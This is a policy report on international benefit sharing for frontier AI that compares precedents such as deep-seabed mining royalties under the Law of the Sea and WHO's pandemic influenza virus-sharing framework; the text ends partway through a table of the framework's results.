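# Precedents for sharing the gains of a concentrated technology across nations

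## What benefit sharing means and why AI raises the question

In international law and policy, benefit sharing means deliberately giving other countries part of the gains from a resource or technology, as money, products, access or know-how. Gains that spread through ordinary trade don't count. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 includes a right to share in the benefits of scientific advancement, and governments have since written more specific rules for deep-sea minerals, seeds and influenza viruses. In *Fair and equitable benefit-sharing*, a legal survey of these rules, Morgera (2017) lists four activities that can create a duty to share: searching living things for useful genes or compounds, using natural resources, conserving land in indigenous territories, and producing and using knowledge. AI fits most naturally under knowledge, where the law is vague. Morgera finds it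 unclear what the 1948 right obliges anyone to do.

### Where frontier AI is built

Nearly all frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, are American or Chinese at the end of 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, reported in July that companies in those two countries develop almost all leading general-purpose models. It also found that most UN member states depend on systems they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local conditions.

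Compute, the processing power needed to train and run models, is the easiest input to count. *Geopolitics of AI*, a set of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips, which leaves roughly 18% for all other countries. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, gives the American share for the first half of 2026 alone as 78%. Ownership has also become more concentrated. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, so some of the chips in other countries probably belong to American firms.

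Older figures of 75% for the United States and 15% for China still circulate, and the UN panel repeats them. They come from an Epoch AI estimate for May 2025 that covers only large computing clusters. The drop in China's share from 15% to 10% therefore reflects a different way of counting and is little evidence that China is losing ground.

Model counts look slightly less lopsided. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) credits the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30, South Korea with 5, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom with one each. "Notable" is a hand-picked category that includes historically significant and highly cited models, so a country can appear on this list without having a model near the frontier. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, using data from late 2025, found that only seven countries had a model among the top 200: the United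 States, China, France, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel. Germany, Japan, India and all of Africa and Latin America had none. According to the same report's figures, reproduced in Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), China's best model trailed the American frontier by 5.3 months and South Korea's by 5.9.

Between 186 and 191 of the UN's 193 members have no frontier lab, depending on whether the five countries that follow the United States and China count as having one.

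A country without a frontier lab can still use AI. The UN panel says that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week. In its November brief, as reported in Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel tells governments that they can use existing systems, adapt openly available models or build narrower ones of their own. Income from AI and control over it are much harder to get. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco. If AI profits become very large, most countries will have no tax claim on the firms that earn them and no say in how those firms build their models.

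### What there is to share, and why anyone would

The most systematic account of benefit sharing for AI comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. There Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, define it as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. They divide the options by what changes hands:

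- Development resources: computing power, data, trained people, and information about how to train models. Governments could pool compute much as European states pool money for particle physics at CERN, or subsidise cloud computing for developers in poor countries.
- Access to finished systems, through applications, through paid connections that let other software call a model (APIs), or through models that anyone can download. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in a summary of the work, suggest lower prices in poorer countries and export finance from the states where the labs are based.
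- Financial proceeds: a slice of company profits or of tax revenue. The proposals include a global fund, a bond that would buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends, and the windfall clause, a company's binding promise to give away a rising share of its profits if they become extremely large.

The form of sharing affects what a country gets and how soon. Suppose Malawi's health ministry wants a tool that helps nurses at rural clinics and works in Chichewa, the country's most widely spoken language. Cheap access to an American model would give it a tool this month, but the model may handle Chichewa badly. Microsoft found lower AI use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, even after adjusting for income and internet access. Development resources would let Malawian engineers fix that themselves over several years, if they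 stay in the country. Money would let the ministry choose, and it might sensibly hire more nurses instead.

The three forms also differ in how much the holder (the state or company that controls the technology) gives up. Chips and training methods could help a recipient build something dangerous or become a competitor. The holder can later withdraw access. Cash avoids both problems, but someone has to agree to pay it.

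Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind calls to share the benefits of AI. The first is economic growth. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and AI may reach rich countries sooner because they already have the computers, internet connections and skills. The second is technological self-determination. Governments want to shape the systems their schools and hospitals will depend on, and to avoid renting them indefinitely from abroad. The third is geopolitical, where the country that has the technology shares it in its own interest. The United States might spread American AI to keep Chinese suppliers out of emerging markets. A country at the frontier of AI might also offer access in return for a promise to follow common safety rules, or share enough of the gains that its rivals see less reason to race.

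People with these different motives can support the same policy and still disagree about whether it worked. Putting a subsidised American model in every Kenyan school would be a success for those who wanted growth or American influence, but a setback for those who wanted Kenyan independence. Dennis and colleagues point out that one side sees the leverage created by sharing as a danger, while the other sees it as an advantage.

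Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect the geopolitical motive to win, and think that AI benefit sharing will probably reinforce the power of the United States and China. They argue that earlier schemes had mixed results and rarely corrected imbalances of power. Their examples are outer space and global health, where countries that supplied genetic material usually failed to get the resulting products. The prediction is reasonable, but the source is a short opinion essay that covers each example in a sentence or two, and the history of older schemes is the obvious place to test it.

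### The arithmetic of free-riding

Even when every country would gain from a sharing scheme, each may do better by letting the others pay for it. Economists call this free-riding.

Suppose ten countries have a common fund. Every dollar a country pays in produces three dollars of benefit, which all ten split evenly whether or not they paid. A country that pays in one dollar gets back only 30 cents from that dollar, a loss of 70 cents, while the other nine countries share the remaining $2.70. Yet if all ten pay a dollar, the fund produces $30 and each country receives $3, leaving it $2 better off than if nobody had paid.

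| Countries paying $1 | Net result for each payer | Net result for each non-payer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | –$0.70 | $0.30 |
| 3 | –$0.10 | $0.90 |
| 4 | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| 5 | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| 9 | $1.70 | $2.70 |
| 10 | $2.00 | none left |

Non-payers do better than payers in every row. A country that stops paying while the others keep paying always gains 70 cents, so if each country considers only its own gain, nobody pays and all ten end up with nothing.

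A government can make its residents share their gains by taxing them, whether or not they consent. A resident who refuses to pay can be fined, then have property seized, and perhaps go to prison. No authority has the same power over states. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and many treaties let a member leave after giving notice. An international court can generally hear a dispute only if both governments have accepted its jurisdiction. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions, but it cannot use them to compel the United States or China, the two countries that matter most for AI, because each has a veto. A treaty also normally binds a frontier lab only through the laws of a government that has joined.

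A treaty among states therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, given how the others will react. The economist Scott Barrett worked out this logic for environmental treaties in the 1990s. In the ten-country example, if members pay only as long as paying leaves them better off than having no fund, the table shows that the treaty needs at least four of them. With exactly four, each gains 20 cents by staying. If one left, the other three would lose money by paying, so they would stop too and the leaver would get nothing. No member therefore has a reason to leave. A fifth member, however, could leave knowing that the other four would keep paying, and raise its gain from 50 cents to $1.20. The treaty settles at four payers and six free-riders, and the ten countries together gain $8 of a possible $20.

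Changing the rules changes that result. If only payers share in what the fund produces, each payer receives $3 for its dollar however many others join, and refusers get nothing. If the benefits must stay open to all, members can penalise refusers, for example by restricting trade with them. The penalty must cost a refuser more than 70 cents, and members must be willing to impose it even though it may hurt them too.

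Real benefit sharing is harder than the example because in most schemes a few holders pay and many recipients collect, whereas all ten countries in the example do both. A holder therefore needs some other reason to take part, usually something it wants from the recipients, such as a virus sample, a market, a vote or cooperation on safety. Holders can also free-ride on one another. If American labs paid 2% of their revenue into a world fund and Chinese labs paid nothing, the Chinese labs would benefit from any goodwill and stability the fund produced and would have lower costs.

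### Four questions for seven regimes

A sharing regime is the treaty, contract or institution that sets the rules, plus the body that runs it. The arithmetic above suggests questions to ask about any such regime.

1. What is the trigger? This is the event that makes a payment or delivery due, such as a sale, the issue of a carbon credit or the declaration of a pandemic. If the event never happens, or if holders can arrange their business to avoid it, a generous formula pays out nothing.
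2. What was actually delivered? Pledges and percentages are easy to find in treaty texts. The dollars, doses or licences that reached recipients are the better measure.
3. What happens to those who refuse? Enforcement can come from courts, contract terms, loss of access, trade measures or damage to reputation, and it has to cost the refuser more than paying would.
4. How has the commitment changed? Sharing rules can erode through renegotiation, falling revenue, the exit of members or side deals that take their place.

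This report draws its evidence from seven arrangements: royalties for all states from seabed mining, vaccines in exchange for samples of pandemic viruses, payments by users of seeds and genetic data, the levy on carbon credits that finances the Kyoto Protocol's Adaptation Fund, the Montreal Protocol's fund to help poorer countries replace ozone-destroying chemicals, patent pools for medicines, and oil revenue funds. In each, a small number of states or companies control something valuable, and written rules assign part of the gains to others. They share money, physical goods or the right to use a technology, which roughly match the options for AI. Most oil funds share wealth within one country, where a government can compel payment, so they can be compared with the arrangements that depend on consent between states.

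This report includes the Montreal Protocol partly because most observers consider it a success. Disappointments alone could show how sharing fails, but not whether the same features also appear in a regime that works. The seven cases are still hand-picked, and they exclude proposals on which governments never reached agreement, so they probably make sharing look easier to start than it is.

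## Seabed mining: royalties for all states

In the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, governments promised all members a share of the income from mining the deep seabed, including members that have no coast and no mining companies. No company has yet mined the international seabed commercially, so no state has received a royalty. Since 1982, governments have weakened the promise and argued about how to divide the money, and the United States has prepared to license mining outside the Convention.

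Companies are most interested in polymetallic nodules, lumps containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese that lie on the ocean floor or half-buried in it. The crew of the British research ship HMS Challenger discovered them in 1873. Companies mainly target the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico.

### The bargain of 1982

The Convention calls the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction "the Area". Part XI makes the Area and its minerals the common heritage of humankind, so no state can own any of it and mining there must benefit everyone. The idea came from Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, who argued for it before the General Assembly in 1967. Many newly independent governments supported it because they expected a few industrial countries to take the minerals otherwise. Part XI covers only minerals, and a separate agreement covers the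 genes of high-seas organisms.

Article 140 requires mining to benefit humankind as a whole, with particular consideration for developing states and for peoples who do not yet govern themselves. The International Seabed Authority, which the Convention created to run the system from Kingston, Jamaica, must share "financial and other economic benefits" fairly and without discrimination, but the article gives no percentages. *Equitable Sharing of Financial and Other Economic Benefits from Deep-Sea Mining* (2022), a policy brief from the Authority, points out that the article combines two ideas of fairness. These are shared ownership, which would suggest similar amounts for everyone, and redistribution, which would suggest more for the poor.

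The 1982 text also gave poorer countries ways to take part in mining themselves. It set up the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority would own and run on behalf of all members. Member states had to provide interest-free loans for half the cost of its first mine and guarantee its borrowing for the other half.

The Convention provides sites for the Enterprise to mine. A company that wants a site must propose an area big enough for two mines of equal estimated value and hand over its survey data. The Authority then chooses one half to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing countries, and the company gets the other. Since the company doesn't know which half it will keep, it has good reason to divide the area evenly.

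The most contentious clause required contractors to promise to sell their mining equipment and know-how to the Enterprise, on fair commercial terms, whenever the Enterprise could not buy something equivalent on the open market. Developing countries that wanted to mine a reserved site could invoke the same promise.

### What the 1994 Agreement took out

The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign the Convention in 1982. They objected to the technology clause, to limits on production, to paying for a competitor to their own companies, and to a voting system in which the states with mining companies could easily be outvoted. By late 1993 sixty states had ratified, enough to bring the Convention into force a year later. Nearly all of them were developing countries that stood to receive a share of the gains, and almost none of the states with the mining technology had joined.

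The remaining members gave way, and governments adopted a second treaty, the 1994 Agreement, on 28 July of that year, less than four months before the Convention took effect. The Agreement formally implements Part XI, but in practice it sets aside many of the original clauses, and it prevails wherever the two texts conflict.

| Subject | 1982 Convention | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Contractors must sell to the Enterprise if it cannot buy elsewhere | No duty to sell. The Enterprise uses the open market or joint ventures, and the Authority may ask contractors to help |
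| Money for the Enterprise | Members lend half the cost of the first mine and guarantee the rest | No duty to fund any mine |
| How the Enterprise mines | It may mine alone | It must start with joint ventures, under the same obligations as other contractors |
| Reserved sites | For the Enterprise or developing countries | Still reserved, but the company that gave up the site gets first refusal on a joint venture there, and may apply for the site itself if the Enterprise leaves it unused for 15 years |
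| Production | Temporary ceilings protect mines on land | No ceilings, and a ban on most subsidies |
| Payments by contractors | 5% of the metals' value for ten years, then 12%, or a lower charge plus a share of profits | No fixed rates. The Authority sets them later, in line with rates for mining on land |
| Aid to countries that mine on land | Compensation or other help | Help only from what remains after the Authority has covered its own costs |
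| Voting | The Assembly, with one vote per state, sets general policy | The Assembly acts on money only after a recommendation from smaller bodies, and any one interest group in the 36-member Council can block a decision |
| Later amendments | After 15 years of mining, three-quarters of states could change the system for all | No such power |

The loss of the fixed payment rates gets less attention than the loss of the technology clause, but it may have cost recipients more. Negotiators now work from a royalty of 2% for a mine's first five years and 6% after that. Over 25 years of steady output, the 1982 schedule would have averaged 9.2% of the metals' value, compared with 5.2% under the rates now being negotiated.

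The Agreement also changed who writes the sharing rules. They now start in a Finance Committee, which decides matters of substance by consensus. The committee must include the five largest contributors to the Authority's budget, at least until the Authority's mining income covers its costs. A few rich states can therefore block a formula they dislike before the other members vote on it.

The 1994 Agreement kept the common heritage principle, Article 140, the reserved sites and the Authority's exclusive right to license. In return for the concessions, most of the countries that had stayed out joined, including Britain, Germany and Japan. The Authority's members now include 172 states and the European Union. The American government signed the Agreement, but the Senate never approved it or the Convention. The other parties had guaranteed the United States a Council seat by setting one aside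 for the country with the largest economy in 1994. They made their concessions before they had a binding commitment from the United States, which had pressed hardest for them.

### Where a royalty would go

Payments start only with commercial production under a mining contract with the Authority. When a contractor begins to sell metal, it pays a 2% royalty, which passes through several intermediaries before any state receives a share.

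Royalties will first replace the dues that members now pay to cover the Authority's running costs. Dues follow the UN's scale of contributions, so rich countries pay most. The proposed budget for 2027 and 2028 is $30.7 million, or about $15 million a year. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026), a detailed record of the July 2026 talks, 49 members were at least two years behind on their dues and six had never paid. The earliest cash benefit of mining the common heritage will therefore be lower dues, with the largest savings going to the countries that are charged the most.

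The Enterprise comes next, at least in draft rules the Finance Committee considered in 2024. Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet note in *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area* that the draft sets no minimum dividend for developing countries and allows the Enterprise to reinvest any surplus. The Enterprise currently consists of an interim director-general, who attends negotiations and studies possible joint ventures.

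The Economic Assistance Fund would compensate developing countries that export metals such as nickel or cobalt from mines on land and suffer serious harm from seabed mining, which could push down world prices. An Economic Planning Commission is supposed to judge the claims, but it does not exist yet, and in July 2026 the Council again failed to agree on how to elect its members. At that meeting the conservation group Oceans North cited an economic model in which land-based producers lose $1.9 billion in a peak year of seabed mining, far more than the Authority would earn that year. If the model is even roughly right, the fund could pay out everything it receives and still leave exporters worse off.

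Member states share what remains. Article 173 of the Convention requires only that administrative costs be paid first, and it lists sharing, the Enterprise and compensation as permitted uses without ranking them. The drafters of the later rules chose to place the other states last, and the members could still reverse that choice.

A second, smaller stream comes from the continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore, where some coastal states have rights. Under Article 82, those that extract oil or minerals there must pay the Authority a share of production, starting at 1% in the sixth year and rising to 7%. Negotiators created this charge as compensation because many states had wanted that part of the seabed to be common heritage too. The Authority must keep this money in a separate account, and it has no working rules for dividing it either.

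### The formula

In 2022 the Authority's staff tested three ways of dividing a given sum among 167 states. All three used population and average income, and the staff preferred what they called the geometric mean formula:

share of a state = √(P × G ÷ g) ÷ (the sum of the same quantity over all states)

P is the state's share of the members' total population, G is the members' average income per person, and g is the state's income per person. A larger population raises the state's share, and a higher income lowers it. Dividing by the sum makes the shares add up to 100%. G is the same for every state, so it cancels out, and a state's share is proportional to the square root of its population share divided by its income.

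The Authority's published figures for three countries show how this works. The fourth column multiplies the result by 10,000 to keep the numbers readable.

| | Population share | Income per person | Population share ÷ income (× 10,000) | Square root | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 20.51% | $1,916 | 107.0 | 10.35 | 7.23% |
| China | 21.23% | $9,320 | 22.8 | 4.77 | 3.34% |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 1.25% | $500 | 25.0 | 5.00 | 3.50% |

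India's square root and published share are both 2.07 times the Congo's. For China, both ratios are 0.95. China, with about 1.4 billion people, receives slightly less than the Congo, which has a seventeenth of its population, because China's average income is almost nineteen times higher.

The square root spreads the money much more evenly among states, because a country with four times the population of another gets only twice the share at the same income. Under what the Authority calls the original formula, which has no square root, India alone would take 27.72% of the total. But the square root also favours people who live in small states. Tuvalu has less than 0.01% of the members' population and an average income almost three times India's, yet it would receive 0.0125% of the total, which would give each Tuvaluan at least three and a half times as much as each Indian.

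The staff judged this version the fairest of the three on standard measures of inequality. They found that if the weight on income were doubled, more states would lose than gain. In every formula they used, population mattered far more than income, and a few states received very large shares.

The economist Dale Squires reworked the scheme in a 2025 report to the Finance Committee. Squires drew on theories of equal opportunity and added weights based on a country's score on the multidimensional vulnerability index, a measure of exposure to shocks that goes beyond income. Adding a weight for vulnerability can leave the poorest countries with less, depending on what it replaces. When Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet calculated shares with the Squires formula, some very poor countries received much less than under the 2022 version. Somalia's share falls from 3.19% to about 0.3%, and the Congo's from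 3.50% to about 1.3%. Brazil, a far richer country, would receive 3.3%.

### How much there would be to share

Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet's assumptions deserve a close look because Greenpeace, which campaigns against seabed mining, commissioned their study. They assume that three nodule mines open in 2028 and another three in 2031, all in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. They take prices and output from an earlier academic model, and royalty rates of 2% and 6% from a financial model that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built for the Authority. They set aside $13 million a year for running costs and a quarter of royalties for compensation. The table gives annual averages in millions of 2018 dollars.

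| | 2028–2030 | 2031–2035 | 2036–2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal sales | 5,550 | 12,600 | 16,050 |
| Contractors' part, before their costs | 5,439 (98%) | 12,096 (96%) | 15,087 (94%) |
| Royalties to the Authority | 111 | 504 | 963 |
| Left for states | 70 | 365 | 709 |
| Average African state | 0.34 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

The average African state would get about $344,000 a year in royalties at first. Zambia would receive $281,000, or 0.001% of its national income. It exports copper and cobalt from mines on land, so it could easily lose more than that through lower prices. The Marshall Islands would receive $11,000 a year, while foreign tuna fleets pay the country about $31 million a year for access to its waters.

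Several of these assumptions make the regime look better than it is. Production in 2028 looks very unlikely because the rules for mining do not yet exist. The study mentions possible costs for the Enterprise but does not deduct them from its figures, so the true remainder would be smaller.

The 98% figure is a weaker argument than it looks because it doesn't subtract the cost of ships, collecting machines and refining. If those costs were 80% of sales, a 6% royalty would equal 30% of the profit. Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet acknowledge that they cannot estimate profits from public information.

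The Authority can also reply that royalties are only part of what contractors would pay. Every contractor needs a sponsoring state, which must supervise it and can tax its profits. Because some sponsors may tax very lightly to attract business, the draft rules include an equalisation measure, a top-up charge that can raise the Authority's revenue from a mine but never lower it. In a presentation on this measure, the International Seabed Authority (2026) cites an average effective tax rate of 43%, from modelling of two mines by the IGF, an intergovernmental forum on mining. The presentation describes the measure as a way to put seabed miners on an equal footing with miners on land, an aim set out in the 1994 Agreement. However, an effective tax rate normally counts all payments to governments, so some of the 43% would go to the sponsor's treasury and not to humankind.

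Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet leave out the equalisation measure, arguing that it would not change the order of magnitude of countries' receipts. Simple arithmetic supports this. Even at ten times the early royalty, or 20% of all sales, the average African state would get only about $4 million a year if nothing else changed. Three mines cannot produce much income for more than 160 countries at any royalty rate a mining company would accept.

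In March 2026, several Council members supported an additional royalty to reflect lost biodiversity (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026), but others thought the science was too limited to put a price on that loss.

### Programmes in place of cash

Because the cash amounts are so small, the Finance Committee has turned to the idea of keeping the money in a common fund and spending it on deep-sea research and training. The 2022 brief suggested a Seabed Sustainability Fund, which Committee documents now call the Common Heritage Fund. Under draft rules from 2024, a management board and a scientific committee would choose projects, and an audit body would check the results. Members could still decide to share cash directly, but in 2025 the Committee recommended making the fund one of the main ways to share the benefits.

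There is a sensible case for this. Eleven thousand dollars would make almost no difference to the Marshall Islands' budget, but a place on a research cruise for one of its marine scientists might have a lasting effect. A fund could save in years when metal prices are high and keep paying after the mines close, so that later generations benefit too. The Authority's staff also argue that many of the Convention's benefits are not financial, and they count orderly management of the seabed, scientific knowledge, and the legal limits on access as benefits to humankind in themselves.

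Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet object that the fund would turn states from owners into applicants. Countries with universities, laboratories and staff who can write proposals would probably win most of the projects, and those are rarely the countries that Article 140 singles out. Some of the spending might also help mining companies, for example by paying for seabed data or environmental monitoring that they would otherwise have to provide. The fund would also be paid last, after the Authority, the Enterprise and the compensation scheme, with no guaranteed minimum.

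The fund would also strengthen the Authority. In the first three years that Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet consider, the $70 million left over would be more than four times the Authority's current annual budget, and bodies within the Authority would decide how to spend that money.

States have not settled how to distribute the proceeds. At the July 2026 meetings, Jamaica said that the fund must not rule out other ways of distributing them. Costa Rica complained that the Council had no separate discussion of the alternatives, and joined Brazil, Indonesia, Switzerland and others in asking for a working system before mining starts. The timing matters because contractors will have a stake in the rules once they are operating, as will any government that has come to rely on lower dues.

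### Mining without the Authority

The Authority has had rules for exploration since 2000, and 31 exploration contracts are in force. It still has no mining code, the set of rules that would allow commercial extraction. In June 2021 Nauru, a Pacific island state that sponsors a contractor, tried to speed up the process by invoking a clause of the 1994 Agreement. The clause gives the Council two years to finish the rules and then, on some readings, obliges it to consider applications without them. The deadline passed in 2023. The Council and most member states hold that the Council cannot approve mining without rules, and it has approved none.

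By the end of July 2026, 46 countries had called for a moratorium or a precautionary pause, mainly because scientists know so little about life on the deep seabed. Other members want the code soon. China argued in July that finishing it would be the best answer to states that act alone. The delay also discourages investment. Many contractors spent much less on exploration than they had planned, which they blame on the missing rules.

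The United States is acting alone. Its Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration license American companies to mine in international waters. The United States has long treated seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, open to any country that has not agreed otherwise. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, had already warned that mining outside the Convention would break international law.

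The first company to apply after Trump's order was The Metals Company, a Canadian firm with subsidiaries in both systems. Two of them, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining Limited (TOML), hold exploration contracts from the Authority, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. A third, The Metals Company USA, applied to NOAA. Its exploration application is the first that the agency has certified since Trump took office. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) reports that conservation groups sued on 30 September because they say NOAA withheld application materials that the public had a right to see.

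Certification does not yet allow the company to mine. It told investors in November that it expected a decision on both its exploration licence and its commercial permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Other companies are also seeking approval. Deep Sea Minerals Corp. said in June that NOAA had found its Pacific application in "substantial compliance" with the rules, according to Schuler's *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026). By contrast, the exploration leases described in Tomassoni's *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (2026) cover 31.5 million acres of federal waters, where the United States needs no other country's consent.

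A mine with a US licence in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone would owe the Authority no royalty. Congress attached a tax on seabed minerals to the 1980 Act to fund any payments a future treaty might require, but the tax could last at most ten years. According to the Authority, the applications also overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres of the areas reserved for poorer countries, roughly the size of Austria. The interim head of the Enterprise told the Council in July that Pardo and the Convention's other founders would be "turning in their graves".

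The Authority has little hold over the United States but some over The Metals Company, through the two exploration contracts. In 2025 the Council asked its expert body, the Legal and Technical Commission, to find out whether contractors were breaking their obligations. NORI and TOML responded by suing the Authority over how it was conducting the inquiry. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes these as the first contentious cases to reach the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the branch of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that hears disputes about the Area.

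On 18 July 2026 the Chamber issued provisional measures, which are binding until it reaches a judgment. It did not rule on the merits, but it gave its first guidance on how the Authority should use its supervisory powers in the meantime and asked for reports on whether the Authority was complying. Six days later the Council told the Commission to clarify its concerns to the contractors or give them the relevant information, and gave it until the second part of the 2027 session. NOAA could issue a mining permit well before then.

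At the same meeting the Council extended NORI's exploration contract. Many delegations wanted to keep the extension separate from the inquiry, and France, Germany and others insisted that it should not prejudge the findings. Greenpeace argued that data NORI had gathered under its contract was used directly in the American application, and that extending the contract without consequences would look like permission. Fair procedure is a good reason to wait for the inquiry. Still, NORI has kept its contract under the international regime while a sister company prepares to mine outside it, so it has lost little so far by trying the American route.

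Members have a stronger measure under Article 137, which forbids them to recognise any claim to minerals taken from the Area outside the Convention's rules. If the countries that refine and buy nickel and cobalt applied that clause to imports, a US-licensed mine could lose many of its customers. The Council has instead discussed asking the Chamber for an advisory opinion on the legal consequences of mining outside the Convention.

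## Pandemic viruses: samples in exchange for vaccines

Countries waiting for seabed royalties had almost nothing that mining companies needed, but poorer countries could withhold influenza samples. Late in 2006 Indonesia stopped sending the World Health Organization (WHO) samples of H5N1, a bird flu virus that sometimes infects and kills people, and demanded better access to vaccines before it would resume. The dispute led to the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011, under which vaccine makers promise WHO a share of their output in return for virus samples. Governments are now trying to extend that exchange to other diseases but have not agreed on how.

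### Indonesia's refusal

For about 50 years before the dispute, national laboratories had sent influenza viruses to a WHO network without asking for anything in return, and drug companies could get the viruses free. Fidler (2008), in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, traces Indonesia's anger to an Australian company that developed a bird flu vaccine from an Indonesian strain. WHO then acknowledged that patent applications had been filed on modified versions of shared viruses without the consent of the countries that supplied the viruses. Indonesia argued that developing countries were giving away the raw material but could not afford the products made from it.

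The refusal gave Indonesia leverage because nobody could easily replace its samples. Bird flu had hit the country hard, and because influenza viruses mutate quickly, laboratories needed fresh samples to keep diagnostic tests and trial vaccines up to date. Older samples, or those from other countries, might not match the virus then spreading in Indonesia. Without Indonesian samples, every country was less likely to notice the start of a pandemic, including rich countries, which could have ignored a complaint about vaccine prices.

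No treaty clearly obliged Indonesia to share its virus samples. The network relied on custom, and the international health regulations in force in 2006 did not cover influenza. Indonesia also drew on the Convention on Biological Diversity, which gives states control over the genetic resources in their territory. The Convention's Nagoya Protocol later added detailed sharing rules. Fidler thinks the Convention fits this case badly because its drafters wanted to reward countries for conserving useful plants and animals, whereas H5N1 had invaded Indonesia and everyone hoped to eradicate it.

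New health regulations that took effect in June 2007 were a bigger problem for Indonesia. They oblige states to give WHO "public health information" about possible emergencies. The American government read this as a duty to hand over virus samples without conditions. On a narrower reading, "information" covers facts about an outbreak but not virus samples.

In March 2007 the United States and Japan offered six developing countries, including Indonesia, $18 million for vaccine manufacturing and a stockpile, but the standoff continued. That May the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states make policy, passed a resolution that recognised states' sovereign rights over their biological resources and asked WHO's director-general to set up a vaccine stockpile and draft standard terms for sharing viruses. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, published during the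 dispute, calls the refusal "potentially dangerous" and records that Indonesia resumed some sharing in September 2007. Indonesia had secured negotiations, but they took almost four more years to produce an agreement.

### How the 2011 Framework works

The Assembly adopted the Framework unanimously. Because it is a resolution and not a treaty, its binding force comes from contracts between WHO and those who receive virus samples.

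1. A national laboratory finds an influenza virus that could cause a pandemic and sends it to the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System, WHO's network of influenza laboratories.
2. Laboratories inside the network exchange the virus under a standard contract known as SMTA1. (The letters stand for "standard material transfer agreement".)
3. A vaccine maker, university or other outsider that wants the virus signs a separate contract with WHO, known as SMTA2. It may normally pass the virus on only to others who have signed a contract with WHO.
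4. Under SMTA2, each maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs chooses at least two commitments from a list of six. It can donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO, or reserve at least 10% for WHO to buy at an affordable price. Two similar options cover antivirals. The other two involve licensing technology to manufacturers in developing countries, either on fair terms or free of royalties.
5. Companies that use the network also pay WHO cash every year, the Partnership Contribution.
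6. If an influenza pandemic begins, companies deliver the promised products to WHO, which distributes them to countries.

The vaccine commitments apply to "real-time production", meaning a share of the output as it leaves the factory. Otherwise a company could fill its rich customers' orders first and send WHO its share a year later. The 10% is negotiable, and a footnote in WHO's template for SMTA2 allows anything from 5% to 20%.

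The template sends unresolved disputes to binding arbitration, but leaves the parties to agree on the conditions. It also leaves the clauses on liability, duration, termination and governing law blank. Arbitration that takes a year would be little help in a pandemic. Because the contract binds only the company, it would not stop a government from blocking vaccine exports until its own population had been vaccinated.

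*Balancing Innovation and Equity* explains that companies' cash payments depend on their sales of ordinary seasonal flu vaccine, so money is due every year whether or not a pandemic occurs. Payment is not obligatory, but most manufacturers pay, probably because they depend on the same network for seasonal flu viruses every year and the amounts are small next to their sales. Some manufacturers complain that WHO listens too little to their views on how to spend the money. According to WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2025), an annual progress report, the money goes to preparing countries for a pandemic, responding to one, and running the Framework's secretariat.

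### What the Framework has delivered

The latest totals come from WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*, an anniversary page with figures up to December 2025.

| Benefit | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from companies | $350 million | Paid |
| Countries that received support | 86 | Support delivered |
| SMTA2 contracts | More than 100 | Signed |
| Pandemic vaccine | About 11% of future production | Promised |
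| Antivirals | Up to 5 million treatment courses | Promised |
| Diagnostic kits | 250,000 | Promised |

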